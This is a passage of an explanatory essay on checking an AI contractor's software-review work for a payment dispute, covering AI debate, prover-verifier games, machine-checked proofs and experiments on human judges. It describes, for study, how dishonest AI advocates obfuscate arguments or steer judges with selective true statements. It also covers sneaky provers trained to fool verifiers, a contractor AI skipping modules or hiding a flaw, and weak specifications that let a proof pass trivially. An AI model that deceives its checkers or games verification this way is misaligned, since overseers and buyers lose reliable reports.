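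The lawyer can use only what the witness said earlier, whereas an advocate questioning a copy can get new answers from the earlier version, even on points nobody raised at the time. The rules that Barnes and colleagues drew up also let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so if an honest advocate gives a clear answer nine times in ten, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one stray answer. A judge deciding a payment should therefore see all ten answers and let the advocate who was questioned explain any stray ones.

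Rule 613 would not always guarantee that explanation, because its requirement does not cover an opposing party's statements. If a court treated the contractor AI's words as those of the company that runs it, the buyer could introduce them without giving the AI a chance to explain.

Copies of the contractor AI could also help with the allegation of concealment. If its operator saved the model and its working context from just after it read module 212, the buyer's advocate could ask that copy whether the module had a flaw. A "yes" would be evidence that the system had noticed the flaw before the report omitted it, but not proof, because the question might prompt the copy to look again and notice the flaw only then.

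### Errors that neither side can find

To refute a lie, an honest advocate must find the false step in the argument for it, which is sometimes infeasible even when the advocate knows one exists. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest advocate picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest advocate can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

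Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest advocate could explain to the judge why nobody can locate the error. But they found that they could build similar arguments without such an obvious weakness for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest advocate keeps adding supporting claims that sound relevant and each have about an even chance of being true. With ten such independent claims, at least one is almost certainly false, and the advocate does not know which.

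The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, since honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there must be an error somewhere. Spot checks help little, because if one step in 1,024 is false, checking a random step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors do not matter.

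Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making advocate A write out the full argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is not always possible, because an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation whose human-checkable version is far too long to write down.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter, branching form of argument but changes the opponent's task. One advocate, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability for the main answer and for each subclaim, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low and splits that subclaim in turn. This repeats until a human judges the last subclaim. The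 prover earns a starting reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with its answer, and more if it correctly identifies errors in the estimates.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the main answer no chance at all. These estimates are consistent because one false subclaim is enough to make the conclusion fail. To benefit, the prover must show that the estimate for a particular subclaim is wrong. It will usually pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only a tenth, and if the prover repeats the tactic at the next level, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The estimator therefore wins when neither side can locate the flaw.

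The estimator's guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator needs more computing than the prover. The extra computing scales with a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims offered at once. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

An honest prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim and make an argument that is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the claim would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies ρ under its mathematical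 name, fractional block sensitivity. The original proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later became co-authors corrected it.

If the only available arguments are unstable, the procedure rejects the prover's claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the danger is people trusting a false answer from a powerful AI system. In a payment dispute, rejecting a true claim can be just as harmful as accepting a false one, and who is harmed depends on which side has to be the prover.

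If the contractor AI must prove that it examined all 1,024 modules, its claim fails if it skipped even one. Splitting the modules into halves ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each level, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1 in 2,048. The estimator's compute must rise with the inverse square of that reward to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much. If the buyer must prove a breach, its advocate can name module 617 and rely on that one subclaim, for which ρ is 1. Prover-estimator debate therefore works much better when the buyer has the burden of proof, provided the buyer's advocate can find a skipped module.

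### True statements that steer the judge

Most of this work is about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an advocate can often choose among several sets of true statements that lead to the same correct verdict. In their example, an advocate proves that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause, although the judge was never asked to decide the cause.

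They analyse a simplified form of this in doubly-efficient debate. The advocate shifts each probability estimate slightly up to hint at one conclusion, or slightly down to hint at the other. Each shift is too small for an honest opponent to challenge successfully, so the advocate's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information in the hints grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the judge has the whole message.

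Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last *N* steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias, so a window of 100 steps can reveal a bias ten times smaller than a check of one step can. In their theorem, an honest advocate with the right answer still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while an advocate whose bias is large enough to detect over the window wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the judge must check every step in the window.

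The formal result matters less for the software dispute than the bridge example does. With *K* equal to 1, the shifts guaranteed to go unchallenged are smaller than 1 part in 2,400, and they would need millions of steps to reveal much. An advocate's choice of what to quote has a much larger effect. Suppose the buyer's advocate can use either a timestamp or an internal message to prove that the contractor AI skipped module 617, but the message also makes the AI look deceitful. If the advocate uses the message, the ruling on module 617 is still correct, but the judge may be more inclined to believe the separate allegation of concealment. The sliding window would not detect this effect, because neither piece of evidence contains an error.

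Courts respond to such tactics by excluding unfairly prejudicial evidence and by letting the other side show the judge the rest of a document. The original debate game doesn't allow the second remedy, because an advocate that leaves the disputed point to supply context loses. A payment procedure would need to give each side a separate turn to supply context.

The judge may also learn things that the buyer wants to keep secret, such as its source code. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that adding a second advocate can shorten the checking but cannot ensure privacy. If both advocates hold the code, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only one holds it, the paper's limits on single provers still apply. The parties would have to rely on a confidentiality order or a similar legal duty.

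### Debating the 1,024 modules

In the software dispute, the buyer's advocate might point out that module 617 was open for only two seconds, and the contractor AI's advocate might reply that module 617 is a copy of module 212. The buyer's advocate could then answer that the two files differ at line 40, where module 212 checks the length of an input and module 617 does not. The judge or an expert can then compare that line in the two files.

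How far the assumptions behind debate hold depends on what the parties are disputing.

| Assumption | Did the AI open all 1,024 files? | Did it read them carefully? |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates cannot falsify the evidence | Holds if a third party kept fingerprints of the log and the entries were true when made | Same condition |
| The judge can decide one challenged step | Holds, because one log entry answers it | Holds in part, because experts may disagree |
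| Small changes in the findings barely affect the answer | Fails, because one unopened file decides it | Holds if the contract sets an average standard |
| An advocate can find any error that exists | Holds, because a program can search the log | Often fails, because nobody may know which flaws the AI missed |

The theorems also guarantee less about a single dispute than a litigant might expect. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make an AI system honest. They assume that human judgments reliably reward correct answers, and they restrict the argument to settings where a few wrong decisions cannot do much damage. A contract comes close to such a setting if it sets a deduction for each skipped module, but not if a single ruling decides the whole 100,000 dollars.

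Finally, the two advocates must be about equally capable. If the contractor AI's advocate is much stronger, it may tell lies that the buyer's advocate cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would use copies of the same model on both sides, which is easy for a developer training its own system but harder for a buyer whose opponent owns the better model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally able systems, one of them truthful. It shows that for some kinds of question a single prover can convince a weak checker without an opponent, if the answer would stay the same even when a small fraction of human judgments were wrong, or if those judgments follow a simple enough mathematical pattern.

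## Prover-verifier games and work delivered in a checkable form

Unlike debate, a prover-verifier game has only one advocate. The party that claims to have performed the contract must demonstrate that it did, and a weaker checker decides whether to accept the demonstration. In the software dispute, the contractor AI would deliver its repairs with something that lets the buyer confirm the work without repeating it. The checker has to catch any errors in the demonstration without a rival's help.

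### Completeness and soundness

A check is *complete* if a contractor AI that performed can always get its demonstration accepted. It is *sound* if a contractor AI that did not perform can never get a demonstration accepted, whatever it tries. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. In a payment dispute, an incomplete check leads to false findings of breach, and an unsound one leads to missed breaches.

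Real checks have these properties only some of the time, but repetition can make up for weak soundness. If one check passes a false claim 30 per cent of the time, five independent checks all pass it only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3 to the power 5). Repetition also makes a true claim more likely to fail at least one check. If each check passes a true claim 95 per cent of the time, all five pass it only 77 per cent of the time, so a rule that rejects after any failure would reject nearly one honest contractor in four. Requiring only four passes out of five raises the honest contractor's chance of acceptance to 98 per cent and the false claim's to 3 per cent.

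Computer scientists make each check independent by using new random choices hidden from the prover. In a textbook example, the prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The checker cannot confirm this by looking, so it secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds.

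One person's checks on one contractor's work are seldom independent in this way. Suppose the 30 per cent arises because three in ten experts cannot recognise a fabricated log entry, while the rest always can. Five experts chosen at random would all pass the false claim 0.24 per cent of the time, but one expert checking it five times would pass it 30 per cent of the time, the same as with a single check. A contractor AI that fabricates entries will also probably use the same convincing format every time. An expert who has found no faults in four modules may read the fifth less carefully.

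### Training a system to give checkable answers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea to machine learning. In the game, the prover argues for a fixed answer whether or not it is right. The verifier has less computing power and tries to find the right answer, so the prover's messages help only as far as the verifier can confirm them. Some versions of the game reward the players for settling into useless habits. Anil and colleagues favour versions in which the verifier commits to a checking rule first and the prover then responds as best it can. A contract can follow the same order by fixing the acceptance test before the work starts, provided that a contractor that has studied the test still can't pass it with bad work.

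*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turned the game into a training method for language models. The training used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers. The prover then trained against that verifier in one of two randomly assigned roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the *helpful* role and with incorrect ones in the *sneaky* role. The sneaky solutions were then added to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

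With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that the verifier would accept. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. Seventy-five people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained purely for correctness as on less heavily optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged them about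 as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

This is mainly evidence about honest mistakes, because the wrong solutions in that test came from the helpful prover. A contractor AI that hides skipped work is more like the sneaky prover, whose solutions people judged less accurately as training went on. That finding comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have distorted it. But the same model plays both provers, under different instructions, so a contractor AI trained this way has practised deceiving its checker.

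The training also requires problems with known answers. A developer could create some for software review by planting flaws in sample modules, though skill at explaining planted flaws might not carry over to real ones.

### The cost of being easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss they call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and the other model's at 80 per cent. If a software review had a similar loss, the buyer would choose between a contractor AI that finds 80 flaws in 100 and one that finds 60 but whose work the buyer can check. The second could still be the better purchase if the buyer has no other way to tell the first from a contractor that finds 20.

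Kim and Lee tried to avoid trading accuracy for checkability by dividing the job between two models. A *solver* is trained only to get the right answer, and a *translator* is meant to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver alone got 57.0 per cent of problems right, the solver with its translator 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained by the ordinary game 22.3 per cent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

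A translated argument can establish an answer without describing how the solver reached it, which is a problem for contracts. Kirchner and colleagues point out that even without a translator, a reader can verify a legible solution while ignoring how the model reasoned. Such a solution could therefore help show that a repair to module 617 works, but not that the contractor AI followed the agreed method or reported everything it noticed.

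In later work, the verifier can ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, set out a common framework for protocols in which a limited but trusted verifier learns to interact with one or more powerful, untrusted provers. They tested old and new protocols on a small problem, deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and on checking computer code with language models. The code task is closer to the software dispute, but its verifier is still a trained model that has to learn what to distrust.

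Other researchers fix the verifier in advance. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes two examples. In one, *Self-Proving Models* by Amit and colleagues, a hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer. No prover should be able to get a false answer past that verifier, while the model's success in proving its true answers is averaged over many questions. This suits a contract because the parties could write the verifier into the terms and run it on the actual delivery.

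In the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues (2026), an efficient program does the checking and consults people for only a few judgments, which define what is correct. This is reasonable if the contract makes the buyer's taste the standard. It is less suitable for deciding whether the contractor AI skipped a module, because the expert who answers that question may be wrong.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

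Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier and allow for that person's errors. Their main example is an AI system that produces a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the discussion starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, a check for overlap between them fails whatever the system answers. If there are *J* requirements, a schedule with a conflict passes a random check with probability at most 1 − 1/*J*.

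The guarantee depends on two numbers. One, *q*, is the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The other, *c*, is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A check exposes a false claim at least when the person performs it correctly and it is one that reveals the problem, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

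If *q* is 30 per cent and the person is right 90 per cent of the time, the result is 37 per cent. The probability of five passes in a row is then up to 0.69 per cent, almost three times the figure for a perfect checker.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by the probability just calculated after each pass, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers. To limit that chance to 5 per cent, the score must reach 20. When *q* is 30 per cent, a perfect checker would need three passes to reach 20, and one who errs one time in ten would need four.

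The theorem does not require the checks to be independent, but that does not help with an expert who cannot recognise fabricated entries. The value of *c* must hold after every possible history, including one in which the person has already made an unnoticed mistake. For this expert, one such mistake makes the next certain, so *c* is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

A true claim must also pass every check. Its chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the AI system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Suppose an expert examines randomly drawn modules and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting work from a contractor AI that skipped one module in ten. The table assumes that an honest contractor AI always answers adequately and each check again costs 150 dollars.

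| Checks the expert performs correctly | Passes needed | Cost | Guaranteed chance that an honest contractor AI is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | $4,350 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | $4,350 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | $4,350 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | $4,650 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | $4,800 | 3% |

The last column gives minimums, because an expert who makes a mistake in a check may still pass an honest module by luck. Even so, the verdict of an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time would be a poor basis for withholding 100,000 dollars under this rule. The parties could instead have a second expert confirm each failure before it counts. If both experts are right 99 per cent of the time and err independently, 30 passes are enough, and an honest contractor AI is accepted 99.7 per cent of the time.

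Random checks are far less useful if a single skipped module counts as a breach. Even a perfect expert would need 3,067 passes, about three times the number of modules, because random draws can pick the same module more than once. Examining every module once would take less work.

A judge may prefer to follow up on suspicious entries rather than check random modules. Zhang and colleagues allow this if a fixed share of the checks remains random. If each check has a 50% chance of being random, and the others are assumed to catch nothing, a perfect expert needs 59 passes instead of 29.

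Short checks can also be easier to perform correctly than one large one. Zhang and colleagues give an example about multiplying large tables of numbers, with assumed figures for mental effort. Five small random checks can meet both error targets in this example, but repeating the whole multiplication with the same total effort cannot. Nobody has measured these reliability figures for people reviewing an AI contractor's work. The paper's simulations used a second AI system as the verifier. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

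### Machine-checked proof as a contract term

Formal proof is the strongest form of checkable work. The parties write a claim in a precise logical language, the contractor AI supplies a proof, and a *proof checker* such as Lean tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any nonsense they invent. The checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. One run of the checker is enough, and the result does not depend on the judge's skill or patience.

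The proof can also be far longer than a judge could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of checked proof in 11 days. The claim takes only one line to state. It says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any integer *n* greater than 2. To know what Claude proved, a reader has to understand that line and the definitions behind it, but can leave the rest to the checker.

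Such proofs have recently become practical for software. Researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

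The properties came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs instead cover every input under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, and show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs.

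A software contract could adopt a promise of this kind. If the agreed class of flaw is memory errors, the contractor AI could deliver a proof for each module that no permitted input causes one. The buyer runs the checker, and an escrow agent releases about 98 dollars for each module whose proof passes. A passing proof shows that no flaw of the agreed class remains in the module, which is otherwise the hardest part of the result to establish. It also matters much less whether the contractor AI read module 617 carefully, because the buyer is paying for the proof instead of the reading.

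The remaining weakness is the formal statement, which may not match what the contract promised. A program that exits as soon as it starts never has a memory error, so a contractor AI could satisfy the no-crash promise by deleting all of the module's functionality. The contract would also have to state formally what the module must still do.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. A buyer asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list, but the formal statement requires only that the result be zero or more. Given the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 satisfies the statement, and the checker accepts the proof.

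Vempaty and colleagues also found that a high acceptance rate can mean little. They rebuilt an earlier system for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on a standard set of coding problems. The checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately written specification, and 94.7 per cent included no formal statement of what the output should be. They blame the way people summarise such systems, since the original design never required these statements. A proof that isn't tied to a separate specification isn't necessarily empty, because a program can state a meaningful requirement within its own code.

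In their own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8 per cent on another. Some of these failures may have other causes, but a buyer who paid automatically whenever a proof passed would have paid for all of the failed programs.

The parties can reduce this risk before they sign by testing the formal statement against examples of bad work. A statement that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe an automatic version that turns the statement into a program and checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. The buyer should choose at least some of the examples, because a contractor AI that writes both the statement and its tests can leave the same requirement out of both.

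Somebody still has to read the statement. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company Succinct used Claude to formalise a research paper, its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until people could audit them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. This is a reason to use one statement for all 1,024 modules in the software contract. If each module needs its own, reading them could take as much work as the review.

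A proof can also fail in practice because something beneath the verified code is wrong. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified cryptographic library that produced incorrect outputs because of a bug in an underlying layer. A week later, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published on Cryspen's website, argued that developers should explain what they verify, against which specification, and what they assume. A contract needs to state the same things, and who bears the loss if an assumption fails. In the software dispute, proofs about a RISC-V processor may give the buyer little assurance if its system runs on different chips.

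The contract should also specify which text prevails if the formal statement and the ordinary-language promise conflict. If the formal statement prevails, payment is predictable, but the buyer bears the risk that the promise was translated badly. If the promise prevails, a judge may still have to decide what it means, although the accepted proof will have narrowed the facts in dispute.

A missing proof is harder to interpret than an accepted one, because the module may be flawed or may be sound but too difficult to prove. Anthropic's project left some targets unproved, and EconoTimes reports that the company is publishing the specifications for them. If the contract treats every missing proof as a breach, an honest contractor AI will lose money on difficult modules and charge more to cover the risk. The parties could instead agree on a lower price for unproved modules and send them to an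 expert.

A proof does not show whether the contractor AI concealed flaws that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose that, while proving the absence of memory errors, the AI notices that module 212 accepts an expired password and does not report it. The proof checker will still accept the work, and whether the AI's silence is a breach depends on whether the contract required it to report flaws other than memory errors.

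## How accurately people rule after hearing opposing experts

Persuasive arguments have no effect on a proof checker, but many claims about a contractor AI's work cannot be stated formally. A person will still have to decide whether the AI read module 617 carefully, or whether it noticed a flaw and kept quiet. To find out how well people choose between opposing sides, researchers have them judge questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some of these experiments used AI advocates and others used human experts, and the results range from no improvement in people's decisions to almost perfect accuracy.

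### Arguments about a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, most of them science fiction of about 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

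The quotations helped and the arguments did not. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they had read the quotations turned out to have done better than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no difference. In court terms, the exhibits were useful and the speeches were not. (A footnote makes clear that Parrish and colleagues were not proposing the method for actual courtrooms.)

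One possible reason is that the writers worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and allowed them up to five minutes for each judgment. With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. They declined to answer in the remaining cases. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results show no sign that the arguments and rebuttals helped.

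One of the rebuttals also shows that a quotation can't prove something is missing from a text. The false answer to a question about an alien ship's main concern involved bounty hunters. The honest writer correctly replied that the story never mentions any, but the judge had to trust the writer or search the story before time ran out. A buyer who alleges that the log has no entry for module 617 faces the same difficulty, although a program can search a log much faster than a person can search a story.

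Judges could also decline to answer. At first, the scoring made it worthwhile to answer if a judge was at least 60 per cent sure. When Parrish and colleagues raised this threshold to 75 per cent, wrong answers after the full debate fell from 20.7 to 13.3 per cent, but unanswered questions rose from 7.1 to 22.0 per cent. Of the answers given, 83 per cent were right under the stricter scoring and 78 per cent under the looser one. A court can't decline to rule, so the burden of proof would decide the cases that these judges left unanswered.

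Debate first succeeded in experiments where the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such experiments. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges gained substantially from debates between AI systems, and that more persuasive advocates made judges more accurate.

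Debate can help a judge a lot when the text is hidden, because the judge starts out knowing almost nothing and learns something from every true passage. A program can also check each quotation against the source, so the experimenters can mark the genuine ones. An advocate for the false answer can still choose misleading passages, but it cannot pass off an invented one as genuine, and its opponent can quote the sentence that follows.

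The comparison also favoured debate, because one debater always argues for the right answer, while the consultants in both experiments did so only half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore have been right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies with human judges that used a harder comparison, *open consultancy*, in which the AI system argues for whichever answer it has reached. The extra help these studies gave judges brought no overall advantage. The researchers knew of no published test in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

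Open consultancy resembles asking a neutral, court-appointed expert. These results suggest that if the parties can find a capable, impartial AI system, listening to it may work as well as holding a debate. But a contractor AI arguing for its own payment is not impartial, and the buyer may be unable to tell whether a third system is.

### Judges who begin with an opinion

A judge may well arrive with views about AI systems or one of the parties, whereas few people hold views about an unfamiliar science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people with differing beliefs judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after debate and fell by 1.3 per cent after consultancy. With debate, people were right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for AI judges told to imitate people with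 particular backgrounds and beliefs.

Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments, with 507 human judges, in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. Each pair contained one true statement and one false statement that fitted a false belief about the whole subject. For instance, people who think that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They may prefer the false statement that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up.

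Each judge first chose the general statement they believed, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy defended one statement, which was false in half of the planned sessions. The judges were told not to look anything up.

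| Procedure | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
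| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of the judges in the main debate condition were right. This is worse than guessing because Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the judges held the false general belief. That makes it possible to test whether debate corrects mistakes, but also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right. If 92 judges guessed at random, they would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time.

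After debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 of the 80 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The two procedures' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects judges' errors than that people rule better after debate than after consultancy.

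Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. It raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A judge in a payment dispute who hears only the contractor AI's explanation could gain similarly unwarranted confidence.

Judges' prior beliefs still strongly affected their accuracy after the main debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among judges who began with the true general belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among those who began with the false one. The second group gained more but had more room to improve, and neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Judges who began with the false belief finished below 50 per cent under every procedure in the experiment.

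In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked judges a related question after the debate, to test whether they had learned about the wider subject. For example, judges who had read the debate about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, almost the same as on the debated question, but the margin of error ran from 49 to 67 per cent, so they may again have been guessing.

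### Confidence, votes and discussion

Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments from the main debate and from the debates that came before a discussion, and found that 61.3 per cent were right. This rose to 74.0 per cent among judges whose confidence was at least 75, and to 75.0 per cent among those at 85 or more. But only 27.6 per cent of the judgments were made with confidence of 85 or more. A procedure that acted only on those rulings would leave nearly three in four disputes undecided and would still get a quarter of the rest wrong.

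Combining the answers of three judges gave the best results. Carro and colleagues did this afterwards, forming 72 groups of people who had read the same debate but never met to vote. A simple majority was right in 45 groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence added only two more, bringing the total to 47 groups, or 65.3 per cent.

Voting raised accuracy about as much as it would if judges made their mistakes independently. Three such judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, would reach a correct majority 64.8 per cent of the time. The make-up of the panel had a much larger effect. With weighted votes, groups in which most members started with the true belief were right 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for groups in which most started with the false one. This is consistent with the old trial lawyers' saying, quoted at the start of Carro and colleagues' paper,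 that cases are won or lost in jury selection. Whether 65 per cent accuracy is enough to decide a payment depends on the standard of proof and on how harmful each kind of error is.

Juries and panels of arbitrators usually discuss a case before deciding it. In the experiment, groups of two to four people talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. After discussion with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy was about three points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A short online chat between strangers is very different from a tribunal's deliberation, but the result is still a reason for arbitrators to write down their individual views before they talk.

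### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges gained much less from these debates than people did. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting belief, they already did well, probably because the facts were in their training data. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent after debate and from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent after consultancy, although only the second fall was statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

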